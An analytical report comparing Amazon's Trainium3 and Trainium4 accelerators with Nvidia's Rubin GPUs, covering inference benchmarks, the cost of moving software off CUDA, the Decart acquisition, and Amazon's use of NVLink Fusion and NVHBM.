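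Nvidia has published far larger gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, August 2026) reported that Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, at as little as one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. Nvidia ran the test itself, using AgentX sessions and the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

In November NVIDIA (2026) reported results for the model Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. When each user received at least 50 tokens a second, Rubin delivered more than 10 times as much output per kilowatt as the GB300. The Rubin results were still provisional.

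These gains can be genuine even though the chip has only 2.4 times the GB300's bandwidth and 2.3 times its FP4 speed, because Nvidia compares the two at a speed the older system can barely reach. A user who receives 50 tokens a second gets one every 20 milliseconds. Suppose the older chip spends 18 of those milliseconds on work that takes the same time however many users it serves. That leaves 2 milliseconds to divide among the users. A chip that is 2.4 times as fast finishes the fixed work in 7.5 milliseconds and has 12.5 left. It also needs less than half as long for each user, so it can serve 15 times as many.

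The MLPerf results fit this pattern. The GB300 system handled 48 requests on 48 GPUs, or one each, while Rubin handled 1,024 on 32 GPUs. The GB300 could have handled many more requests at a slower speed for each user, which would have narrowed the gap.

Customers who pay for very fast responses may therefore see gains close to Nvidia's figure. Others will probably see gains closer to AWS's figure, which almost matches the increase in bandwidth. For training, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports gains of up to two times, which agrees with AWS.

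Rubin is probably the better value for much of AWS's inference, judging by its cost per unit of bandwidth and its position in AgentX. The size of its lead is very uncertain because the Rubin results come from Nvidia and the price AWS actually pays is secret. Trainium3 still gives AWS a cheaper alternative to the Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the August order, at least for customers whose software runs on it. Chen and Patel (2026) found in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium's software was improving fast but was "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

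### Trainium3SR, a system for fast answers

On 1 December AWS also introduced Trainium3SR, a system that uses a different chip for each of the two phases of inference. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and a new Amazon chip generates the answer (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Like Nvidia's Groq LPUs, the new chip keeps its data in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself.

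Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new open model. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 when the SRAM chips generate the output.

Ergo's size makes that speed difficult to reach with HBM. According to Xie and colleagues, the model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the system has to read 27.5 gigabytes per token, or about 60 terabytes a second at 2,200 tokens a second. Serving a single user at that speed would take the full memory bandwidth of more than 12 Trainium3 chips. Operators can reduce the bandwidth needed by having the model draft several tokens at once and check them together, but it is still very high.

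Storing all of Ergo at half a byte per parameter would take about 550 gigabytes. Four Trainium3s can hold that in HBM, but holding it in SRAM would take a large number of chips. The extra speed of SRAM chips therefore probably costs more per token and makes most sense for customers who will pay to have an agent finish sooner.

Nvidia sells a similar combination, with Rubin GPUs and the Groq 3 chip, and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. Nvidia's figure is a projection and Amazon's 2,200 is a peak from its own demonstration, so they don't show which system is better. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and AWS expects to add capacity over the next few months.

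### Trainium4 and the Nvidia chips it will face

Garman said that Trainium4 will have ten times the FP4 speed of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. In December 2025 Amazon was aiming for at least six times the performance, and Garman said that the chip was now doing better than Amazon had projected. He expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to enter production in the second half of 2027.

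Applied to Trainium3's specifications, those multiples give these figures for one chip:

| | Trainium4 (target) | Vera Rubin (on sale) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | About 25 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 24.5 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

The FP4 figure again assumes that Trainium3 runs FP4 no faster than FP8. If Trainium4 meets these targets, each chip would have the same amount of memory as a Rubin GPU and 28% more bandwidth, whereas a Trainium3 chip has only about a quarter of Rubin's bandwidth. Trainium4 would be cheaper than Rubin per unit of bandwidth if it cost less than about $4.10 an hour, which is nearly four times what Trainium3 costs.

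But if Nvidia keeps releasing a new chip every year, Trainium4 will probably arrive at around the same time as Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra. AWS will put most of its Trainium4 chips into service in 2028, the second year of the August order. Amazon may therefore match Rubin's hardware about a year late and still be behind Nvidia's latest chip.

Specifications can also change before a chip goes on sale. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. Nvidia now lists 19.2, 13% less. A similar shortfall would leave Trainium4 with about 21 terabytes a second, still slightly more than Rubin.

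Garman said that Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, but it is unclear how he was measuring efficiency. If he meant FP4 arithmetic per watt, a chip with ten times the speed would draw five times the power, and an AWS site with a fixed power supply could hold far fewer Trainium4 chips than Trainium3 chips. He may instead have meant efficiency on a typical workload, where the gain in speed would be much smaller than ten times.

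Trainium4's performance will also depend on the links between its chips, for which Amazon plans to support Nvidia's NVLink technology.

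## Which customers can move from Nvidia to Trainium

Before a customer can benefit from Trainium3's lower cost, engineers have to move the customer's programs from Nvidia's chips. That work costs about the same whether the customer rents ten chips or ten thousand.

Suppose the move costs $1.25 million, the pay of five engineers for half a year, and Trainium then halves the customer's accelerator bill. A company that spends $100 million a year on accelerators gets its money back in about nine days. One that spends $200,000 a year needs twelve and a half years, far longer than the chips will last. (These figures are invented, and the bill falls only if AWS passes its savings on in the rent.)

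### What CUDA is

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and Nvidia has been adding to it since 2006, according to the news outlet Semafor. It includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, libraries of ready-made routines, and debugging tools.

Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, a free framework that lets them multiply two huge tables of numbers with one line of code. PyTorch calls Nvidia's routines to do the work, so a developer can depend on CUDA without ever seeing it. Wheatley writes in *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* (2026) that developers who move to another chip have to rewrite much of this underlying code, and that getting a model to run well can take months.

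In December 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA software comes mainly from the millions of outside developers who have contributed to it. When researchers publish a new method, their code usually runs on Nvidia's GPUs first, and users of other chips have to wait for someone to adapt it.

### What moving a model involves

A PyTorch model is a sequence of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or turning scores into probabilities. PyTorch has more than a thousand operators, and Trainium needs a working version of each one the model uses. If one is missing, the program either stops or sends that step to the CPU. If the CPU does even 1% of the work and is 100 times slower at it, the whole model takes about twice as long to run.

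A kernel is the program that carries out an operator on the chip, and the fastest kernels closely fit one chip's memory. For example, when a model reads 8,000 tokens, each of its attention calculations compares every token with every other, which makes a table of 64 million numbers. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, never stores the whole table. It avoids most of the slow reads and writes to HBM by working through blocks small enough for the fast memory on the processor, and the best block size depends on the chip.

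A kernel for an Nvidia GPU divides the work among thousands of threads, each of which handles a few numbers. Chen and colleagues explain that Trainium works on tiles, which are whole blocks of a table. A line-by-line translation would therefore run badly, and engineers usually have to redesign the kernel for Trainium.

They write only some kernels by hand, and a compiler turns the rest of the model into instructions for the chip. The compiler sets the order of the operations and where the data is kept, and it combines neighbouring operations so that the chip reads the data once instead of several times. If it does this badly, the answers are still right but much of the chip sits idle.

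Next, the engineers have to check the model's calculations. Two chips can give slightly different results for the same sum because they round at different points. In one common 16-bit format, 256 plus 1 comes out as 256, since the next number the format can hold is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Most such differences are harmless. To find the ones caused by bugs, engineers compare the chips' results one layer of the model at a time, then test the quality of the finished answers. Training needs longer tests because a small error can build up over weeks.

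A model that answers users also needs serving software, which groups their requests into batches and manages the key-value cache. Developers improve these programs constantly, but not for every chip at once. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues counted more than 70 changes to projects such as vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The AgentX test covered only Nvidia and AMD chips at the time. Trainium3 now runs vLLM too, so a customer with a popular open model can skip much of the work of adapting serving software.

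Moving to Trainium requires debugging throughout. A developer who gets an obscure error on an Nvidia GPU can usually find a solution online. Trainium has far fewer users, so the customer may have to ask Amazon for help.

### Amazon's two routes

Amazon offers two ways of programming Trainium, which TechSpot describes as a "hard mode" and an "easy mode".

In hard mode, engineers write their own kernels and control the order of operations and memory use. This suits Anthropic and OpenAI, whose commitments to Trainium are so large that a small gain in speed is worth a lot. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, says these companies will work hard for the last 5% of performance.

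Easy mode converts PyTorch programs automatically. Amazon released its tool for this, TorchNeuron, to all developers as a public beta in October 2026 and is also releasing it as open source (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*). According to Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026), developers change one setting instead of rewriting their code. They replace "cuda" with "neuron" in the command that sends the model to the chip.

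TorchNeuron is a big improvement on PyTorch/XLA, the software Amazon offered before. Chen and Patel explain that PyTorch/XLA recorded a program's operations and ran them later in groups, at points the developer had to mark. It also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips, so researchers used to Nvidia's GPUs had to relearn how to write a training program. TorchNeuron can run each operation as soon as the program reaches it, as PyTorch does on a GPU, which makes mistakes much easier to find.

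Changing one word is enough only for code that stays within PyTorch. If a company has added its own CUDA kernels to a model, someone still has to write Trainium versions of them.

Trainium3 initially suited expert programmers better than most researchers. Each chip has eight cores, and at launch developers could use them only singly or in pairs, so they had to divide the work within every chip. SemiAnalysis wrote that the best kernel engineers wanted this arrangement, but that most researchers would prefer to be able to treat all eight cores as one processor before adopting Trainium widely. Amazon planned to support that starting in mid-2026.

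### SemiAnalysis's trial of Trainium3

In October 2026 Chen and Patel reported that SemiAnalysis's engineers had spent a couple of weeks training models on Trainium3 racks. The engineers used TorchNeuron and TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models.

They had a "great" experience overall but ran into "a couple of bugs", and judged the software far less mature than CUDA. They called Trainium's profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing at each moment, "way better" than Nvidia's and AMD's. Amazon also runs automated tests of its software on up to 80,000 cores, whereas SemiAnalysis had struggled to get other accelerator companies to give their engineers a reasonably stable set of test machines.

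Two weeks is enough time to find out whether ordinary training code runs, but not how often a run on thousands of chips fails over two months, which matters more to a company training a large model. SemiAnalysis's engineers test accelerators for a living, so a typical company would probably need longer to get past the same bugs.

A month later Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer the "humongous challenge" it had been on Trainium. Their article was about inference, for which Amazon can prepare a limited number of popular models in advance. Researchers who train models keep trying new designs, and any new design may need an operator that nobody has yet tested on Trainium.

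Both assessments are much more favorable than SemiAnalysis's earlier ones. In December 2024 the firm wrote that software bugs and poor networking had made the first Trainium chip "underwhelming" for training generative AI.

### Anthropic and Reactor

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a customer can move. Chen and Patel report that it serves users from Trainium2 and Trainium3 and uses the chips to generate text for reinforcement learning, which is much like ordinary inference. In both cases the model's design stays fixed for months, so engineers can tune a few kernels and keep using them.

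Anthropic was also unusually well prepared to switch chips. Semafor reported that it had trained earlier Claude models on both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its engineers knew how to run a model on more than one kind of chip. Software may not be the main concern for a customer of this size. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that scale, speed of delivery, close partnership and price matter more to the big AI labs than advanced software.

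Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, is closer to an ordinary customer. TechSpot, drawing on Bloomberg's November feature, reports that the startup began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026. A few Amazon employees and a large group of AI agents helped, and the model was running within a couple of months. Co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen was surprised by how quickly Trainium's software was improving and said Reactor now has "the playbook", so its next model should take less time.

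Reactor moved one model to Trainium but still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. It started that work about seven months before TorchNeuron's public beta, so a company starting now would have better tools. But Amazon can't lend several employees to each of its thousands of smaller customers.

Amazon names other companies that have moved some work to Trainium. Schultz writes that Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the physical world, gets nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar on Trainium as on the alternatives. Uber is piloting Trainium3. These examples come from Amazon, which has no reason to publicise customers who tried Trainium and gave up.

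### The sceptics' case

TechSpot names Joe Fioti, chief executive of the AI compiler startup Luminal, among the sceptics in Bloomberg's feature. Fioti has direct experience of the problem because he used to work on machine-learning accelerators at Intel, according to AI Engineer. Luminal's compiler tries many ways of running a model on a given chip and keeps the fastest. Fioti therefore also has a commercial interest, since a customer who can move to Trainium with Amazon's free tool has less reason to pay for Luminal's.

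A program can run on Trainium and still run too slowly to save money. In AgentX, Trainium3 did about 2 to 2.3 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, but it used software that Amazon's engineers had tuned. If a customer's automatically converted model ran at less than roughly 45 to 50% of the tuned speed, the GB300 would be cheaper. TechSpot says that code from easy mode "may not be perfectly efficient". A 10 or 20% loss of speed would leave most of Trainium3's advantage, but a model with unusual operators could lose far more.

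Developers also design models to suit particular chips. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which is why the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. He concludes that Nvidia's software advantage "was never really about CUDA". If he is right, some models would run slower on Trainium even with a perfect conversion tool, because a compiler can't change the size or number of a model's experts. Amazon would benefit in the same way when a developer designs a model for Trainium from the start, as Anthropic is well placed to do.

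### Whether coding agents remove the obstacle

Amazon says that AI coding agents have sped up its improvements to Trainium's software. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs, told Globes that Amazon's engineers had reached a "dead end" and then used coding agents to build two new tools that made the chip perform much better. *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon's new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Hundt, 2026) says that agents also drive Amazon's evaluation of TorchNeuron.

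Agents are well suited to writing kernels. An agent can check a new kernel's output against the existing GPU version on any input and measure its speed, so it can try thousands of versions without a person checking each one. Faults that appear only after days of training on thousands of chips are harder for agents to fix, because each test is slow and expensive.

Judgements about chip software, including the October verdict on Trainium, can go out of date quickly. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis once gave AMD, the other large American maker of GPUs, no chance of catching up with Nvidia because AMD's software was broken. Six months later, the firm thought AMD had a meaningful chance.

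Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents to make CUDA faster. But easier programming helps Trainium more, because Nvidia benefits from the difficulty of leaving CUDA, which agents reduce. Agents have probably already removed most of the difficulty of running a standard model on Trainium. The evidence is weaker for research training and for companies with a lot of their own CUDA code. Reactor had help from Amazon's employees as well as agents, so its experience doesn't show what a customer can do with agents but without Amazon's help.

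### What Amazon wants from Decart

On 23 November 2026 Amazon announced that it would buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack and hire the Israeli startup's founders, researchers and engineers. Amazon gave no price, but *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source for the amount in its title. It also says Amazon isn't buying Decart's AI models. The deal still needs regulatory clearance. Globes reported that Amazon will pay in shares and that the payment depends on targets over five years, so the final cost could be lower.

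Decart's software makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) links the purchase to Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside AWS, where ease of use will matter more. A company that installs Trainium racks in its own building will want to run its models without Amazon's engineers on site.

Amazon could recover the $7.5 billion price even if no Nvidia customers switched to Trainium because of Decart's software. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 per Trainium3, that sum would buy roughly 330,000 chips. If the software made a fleet of 2 million Trainium3s one-sixth faster, Amazon would gain the equivalent of roughly 330,000 more without needing extra power or manufacturing capacity, both of which are scarce.

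CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future* had already reported in December 2025 that Decart's real-time video model ran four times faster on Trainium3. Anthropic left advanced talks with Decart, and Nvidia declined to reopen its own negotiations, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026).

The price suggests that Amazon still saw a lot of room for improvement in Trainium's software a month after it released TorchNeuron.

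### Sorting AWS's customers

| Customer | Who does the work of moving | How readily the customer can move |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | Their own engineers, with Amazon's help | Readily for inference, less so for research training |
| Bedrock users | Amazon | Without noticing, once Amazon has the model running on Trainium |
| Companies with standard PyTorch code | A small team with coding agents | Probably within weeks or a few months |
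| Companies with their own CUDA kernels or Nvidia-only libraries | Specialist engineers | Slowly, or not at all |
| Government agencies promised Nvidia GPUs | Staff or contractors with security clearance | Probably slowly |

The labs have the most to gain from moving, but they don't want to depend on one supplier, and their models differ. Patel says that OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, and that this leads the two companies to favor different hardware. Anthropic's success with Trainium therefore doesn't mean OpenAI would succeed with it too.

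Bedrock has hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Schultz, and Amazon had to move each model only once for all of them. These customers are by far the largest group, though Amazon doesn't say how many chips they use.

Companies that rent GPUs directly vary the most in how easily they could switch. A company that serves a popular open model through vLLM could switch fairly easily, but one that uses Nvidia's libraries for physical simulation, graphics or large data-processing jobs may have nothing to switch to, because Amazon built Trainium only for AI. Many companies also have no strong reason to try. If accelerators are a small part of a company's costs, its engineers can probably do something more valuable than move working code.

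Government agencies will get Nvidia chips under the August plan, though Amazon hasn't said whether the agencies insisted on them. Systems for Secret data need security approval, so changing the chip and all its software would probably require new reviews. Contractors may also have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA years ago.

### Who the 2 million GPUs are for

The GPUs appear to be mainly for customers who choose Nvidia and rent the chips directly, whether they are AI labs or companies with CUDA code. The government's 100,000 GPUs are at most 5% of the total. Bedrock probably needs a modest share, since Amazon already runs most of it on Trainium and saves money by moving the rest.

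The best evidence of actual use is a Fortune (2025) report that OpenAI would use "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips through AWS under a deal the companies announced in November 2025. If that meant 500,000, for example, OpenAI's chips would equal a quarter of the August order. But OpenAI was to start using AWS immediately, nine months before Amazon announced that order, so many of its chips must come from earlier purchases.

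This is limited evidence for an order this large. Amazon hasn't named the customers, and the uses it lists could apply to almost any of them. Because Trainium is scarce, some of the GPUs may go to customers who could have used either chip.

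## Nvidia technology inside Amazon's own systems

Nvidia could also earn money when an AWS customer chooses Trainium. Amazon is designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's scale-up interconnect. In August 2026, Amazon agreed to work on Nvidia's custom memory, NVHBM. Trainium3 uses neither technology. Nvidia also supplies AWS with CPUs and networking equipment that compete with Amazon's own.

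### What NVLink Fusion supplies

The main component is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that goes into the same package as the customer's processor and connects it to NVLink. Cables run from the package to Nvidia's switches, which pass data between any two accelerators in the rack. Nvidia says the system can connect up to 72 chips at 3.6 terabytes a second each. Nvidia also offers a rack design called MGX, with its power supply and liquid cooling, and access to the manufacturers that already build Nvidia's racks.

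NVLink lets one chip read or write another's memory directly, without software having to package the data as a network message. NVLink's switches can also do some arithmetic. When 72 chips each hold part of a sum, the switches add the parts and return the total, so the chips don't have to pass partial results among themselves.

Nvidia says that developing all this independently can take years and cost billions of dollars. But Amazon had already done much of it for Trainium3. According to SemiAnalysis's *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), AWS was the first company after Nvidia to ship a rack in which switches connect every accelerator to every other.

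### A common rack for Trainium and GPUs

At its re:Invent conference in December 2025, Amazon said that Trainium4 "is being designed to support" NVLink Fusion. It planned to put Trainium4, its Graviton CPUs and its own network adapters into MGX racks, so that its GPU and Trainium servers would share one rack design. Nvidia called the plan the first step in a "multigenerational" collaboration.

A common rack could mean only that both kinds of server fit the same frame, power supply and cooling. AWS already uses many MGX racks for Nvidia GPUs, and NAND Research notes that if Trainium shared the design, AWS would not have to engineer a new rack for each generation of the chip. AWS has to plan its buildings years ahead, and a common rack would give it more time to decide which chips to install. It would also make it easier to replace GPUs with Trainium or Trainium with GPUs.

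A closer arrangement would put Trainium chips and GPUs on the same NVLink network. A GPU could process the prompt, which benefits from its fast arithmetic, and then pass the key-value cache to a Trainium chip to generate the answer. NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes a second in one direction, so moving a 20-gigabyte cache would take about 11 milliseconds.

But AWS can divide the work this way without NVLink. 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场* (2026), a Chinese report on a technical keynote at re:Invent, describes Trainium3 or Trainium4 processing prompts and passing the work to Trainium3SR over Amazon's own network. One of Amazon's newest network cards would take about 100 milliseconds to send the same 20 gigabytes, ten times as long as NVLink. That is still short compared with the seconds an agent may wait for its first token.

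Amazon and Nvidia haven't said how closely they will combine Trainium chips with Nvidia GPUs. On its product page, Nvidia describes customers using custom accelerators and GPUs "in the same data center", which wouldn't require a shared NVLink network.

### NeuronLink and NVLink in Trainium4

NeuronLink is Amazon's name for its own scale-up interconnect, whichever standard carries the data. In Trainium3 it uses PCIe, a common standard for connecting the parts of a computer, and each chip can send 1.2 terabytes a second over it. Patel and colleagues wrote that Amazon would start with PCIe switches and later move to UALink, which ABI Research describes as an open alternative to Nvidia's technology.

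In the same article, Patel and colleagues expected two versions of Trainium4, one with UALink and one with NVLink. They thought the NVLink version might arrive late because its extra chiplet needs more testing and most of the relevant Nvidia engineers would be busy with Rubin. An Investing.com report, *Amazon adopts NVLink Fusion for Trainium4, Astera Labs stock unfairly hit* (2025), also described a chip that would use both, with NVLink for racks that mix Amazon's and Nvidia's hardware.

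According to 凤凰网, Amazon said in December 2026 that Trainium4 will have twice Trainium3's NeuronLink bandwidth and link up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up system.

| | NeuronLink in Trainium3 | NeuronLink in Trainium4 (target) | NVLink 6 through NVLink Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, each way | 1.2 TB/s | About 2.4 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Chips in one linked system | Up to 144 | Up to 1,152 | Up to 72 in a rack |

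Nvidia advertises 3.6 terabytes a second, counting both directions, so the table shows half that figure. If Amazon meets its target, NeuronLink will be faster per chip than the version of NVLink planned for Trainium4. It will also link 16 times as many chips as one NVLink rack, though Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to extend NVLink across racks to 144 chips or more.

A larger system helps with mixture-of-experts models because each chip can hold fewer experts. Amazon's Ergo has 256 experts that the software can spread over different chips, according to Xie and colleagues. A 72-chip system has to put three or four experts on each chip, while a larger one can give every expert its own chip. But 1,152 chips is the maximum size, and it is unclear whether all of them can exchange data at full speed.

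Trainium4 will therefore almost certainly use NeuronLink, and a version with NVLink is still likely but has no public date. In August Nvidia repeated that Annapurna would support NVLink Fusion "starting with Trainium4". In the 1 December remarks that Haranas quotes, Matt Garman gave the chip's speed, memory and power efficiency but didn't mention NVLink. Amazon may limit NVLink to some Trainium4 racks or introduce it after the NeuronLink systems.

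Amazon would still have reasons to make the NVLink version. The chip would work more closely with GPUs, and it could appeal to companies that buy Trainium for their own data centres, since many of them may already have MGX racks. Nvidia would then be helping Amazon sell a competing chip for use in data centres designed for Nvidia's systems.

### How NVHBM differs from ordinary memory

The bottom layer of a high-bandwidth memory stack is a piece of silicon called the base die, which connects the memory chips above it to the accelerator. The memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes, is normally on the accelerator, next to the wide set of connections to the stack.

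NVHBM moves the controller into the base die and uses a narrower connection, which leaves more room on the accelerator for arithmetic units. Nvidia claims that NVHBM provides up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more area for computing than standard HBM4E, a coming generation of memory.

Memory uses only part of an accelerator's electricity, so the power saving would make room for only about 3% more chips. NVIDIA calculates that a 1-gigawatt data centre with 2,000-watt accelerators could fit up to 15,000 more, and a gigawatt could run at most 500,000 such chips.

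Nvidia also estimates that NVHBM and NVLink Fusion together would raise each accelerator's overall performance by 30%. For work limited only by bandwidth, 30% more bandwidth gives at most 30% more tokens, so Nvidia's estimate is close to a best case. HBM4E was still at the sampling stage when Nvidia made these comparisons, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

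#### What Amazon agreed to in August

Amazon wrote that Annapurna "will now work with" NVHBM, which "would give Trainium access to faster, more power-efficient memory". Nafea Bshara of Annapurna told Nvidia that Amazon looked forward to the collaboration benefiting "future AWS infrastructure designs". Neither statement commits Amazon to using NVHBM in a product, and Amazon hasn't promised to buy any or named a chip that will use it.

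StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* described Trainium4 as "first in line" in its headline, but Nvidia named the chip as the first for NVLink Fusion, not for NVHBM.

Trainium4's specifications also suggest that it will use standard memory rather than NVHBM. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to have eight stacks of HBM4, the generation before HBM4E. With eight stacks, Amazon's current target of about 24.5 terabytes a second works out to 3.1 per stack. Samsung's standard HBM4E reaches up to 4 terabytes a second per stack, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory*, so NVHBM with Nvidia's full 30% gain would reach about 5.2. Eight such stacks would provide nearly 42 terabytes a second, far above Amazon's target.

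It is more plausible that a later Trainium chip will use NVHBM. Nvidia says NVHBM uses the same technology as its future GPUs, and *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that custom memory will arrive with Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia's own GPUs won't have it until then, Trainium probably won't either.

### Vera beside Graviton

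Nvidia's Vera CPU can run beside GPUs, preparing their data and managing their work. It can also run in a machine without accelerators, where it does the ordinary computing for AI agents. In that role it competes directly with Amazon's Graviton, which does the same work. In the agent system Amazon showed in December, Graviton5 runs the agents' software tools.

Nvidia's Vera CPUs will probably reach AWS mostly in Nvidia's racks. A Vera Rubin rack has one Vera for every two GPUs. If AWS took all 2 million GPUs in racks with that ratio, it would also receive 1 million Nvidia CPUs. The actual number will be lower, since AWS also rents GPUs in smaller machines that may use other CPUs.

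In August Amazon called Vera an "additional option" for agents and gave no quantity for separate Vera machines. It has kept expanding Graviton, and Meta is already a large buyer. Dotson reports that the Graviton5 machines launched in December include models with up to 600 gigabits a second of network bandwidth and others with up to 3 terabytes of memory.

NVLink Fusion could also let Amazon use its own Graviton CPU where Nvidia would normally supply its Vera CPU. It includes NVLink-C2C, which connects another company's CPU directly to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia would lose the CPU sale but could earn something from the connection.

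### Amazon's network around Nvidia's GPUs

NVLink and NeuronLink connect chips in one or a few racks. Amazon connects larger numbers of machines with its Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network, which runs on the company's Nitro cards. Nitro also takes networking and security work off each server's main processor, and Amazon designed it so that even its employees can't reach customers' data.

AWS puts Nitro and EFA in its Nvidia machines too. In December Garman said the new Vera Rubin UltraServers use EFA on the seventh-generation Nitro card, which carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the previous card. Customers who rent Nvidia's GPUs from AWS therefore depend on Amazon's hardware for security and for connecting to the rest of the cloud. Amazon said in August that future Trainium machines with NVLink Fusion will also use Nitro and EFA.

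Nvidia is nevertheless gaining some of AWS's networking business. The March GPU deal included networking equipment, which Ian Buck of Nvidia said AWS will use for its biggest customers. The joint networking project announced in August involves tuning Nvidia's Spectrum equipment for large GPU clusters, according to StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*.

Buck's statement is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that EFA connects all of its GPU and Trainium instances. AWS might use Nvidia's switches between machines with Amazon's network cards, or use Nvidia's complete network only in special systems for its largest customers. Either way, Nvidia's equipment seems intended for large groups of GPUs, so AWS's use of it doesn't show that Trainium needs Nvidia's network.

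### Can Amazon drop Nvidia's parts?

Weng (2026) argues in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* that Nvidia is extending its advantage from GPUs to the memory of other companies' AI chips. NVHBM is a version of custom HBM, an existing idea, but Nvidia manages the design and offers it only through NVLink Fusion. Weng thinks Nvidia wants to define how future custom chips connect to memory and to each other.

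Nvidia's memory design, NVHBM, could be harder for Amazon to abandon than Nvidia's links. If Amazon removed the memory controller from Trainium and built the chip around NVHBM's narrow connection, it would have to redesign part of the chip to use standard memory later. NVHBM would make it easier to change memory suppliers, since Nvidia plans one standard version that several of them will make, but Amazon would depend on Nvidia for the design.

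Nvidia's NVLink chiplet connects to the processor through UCIe, an open standard. Nvidia says this leaves customers free to choose other options for current or future chips. If Amazon switched, it would have to redesign and retest the package, but it could keep much of its processor. Amazon also already uses NeuronLink and can continue with it if NVLink Fusion is late or expensive.

Amazon has changed important suppliers before. Marvell, an American chip designer, helped develop Trainium2, but Patel and colleagues report that Marvell took far too long and lost the work on Trainium3 to Alchip, a Taiwanese competitor. They also write that Amazon replaced Samsung's memory with faster memory from SK Hynix and Micron. Both changes came with a new generation of the chip, which is probably when Amazon could drop Nvidia's parts too, since switching in the middle of a generation would be much harder.

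Amazon also has a practical reason to keep its own racks. Patel and colleagues describe Trainium3 racks with a spare switch tray, so technicians can replace a faulty one while customers' programs keep running. On Nvidia's comparable racks, operators first have to move the programs elsewhere.

Even if Amazon adopted NVLink widely, Nvidia would probably earn far less from a Trainium chip than from a GPU. SemiAnalysis estimates $53,000 for a GB200, which would include up to $35,000 of operating profit at Nvidia's operating margin of about 66%. If Nvidia made $3,500 on the links in each Trainium4 (an invented figure), it would need ten Trainium chips to make up for one lost GPU. Nvidia would gain much more if a shared rack persuaded AWS to keep buying GPUs.

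The evidence so far suggests that Amazon treats Nvidia's technology as an option for Trainium and doesn't depend on it. The risk of dependence is greater for chips after Trainium4, particularly if NVHBM performs as well as Nvidia claims and Amazon designs a chip around it.

#### Fees and licence terms

Neither company has published what Amazon will pay for NVLink Fusion or NVHBM. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* describes NVLink Fusion as a way for Nvidia to sell a ready-made block of chip design. Nvidia may also sell Amazon finished chiplets, switches or rack parts. Memory makers will offer the NVHBM stacks, so Amazon would probably buy from them. How Nvidia would earn money from each stack is unclear.

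Patel and colleagues believed that AWS had negotiated favourable terms for NVLink and was unlikely to be paying Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%. They reasoned that Nvidia would accept a lower margin to keep AWS tied to its wider system. This is their inference, but it fits Amazon's position as a large GPU buyer with its own interconnect.

Amazon is one of several companies that have signed on to NVLink Fusion. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* lists Marvell, MediaTek, Fujitsu, Arm and Samsung among the others. Annapurna will be the first to work on NVHBM, which suggests that Nvidia expects others to follow. Nvidia also says customers can use as much or as little of NVLink Fusion as they want, but Amazon's contract could still require minimum purchases.

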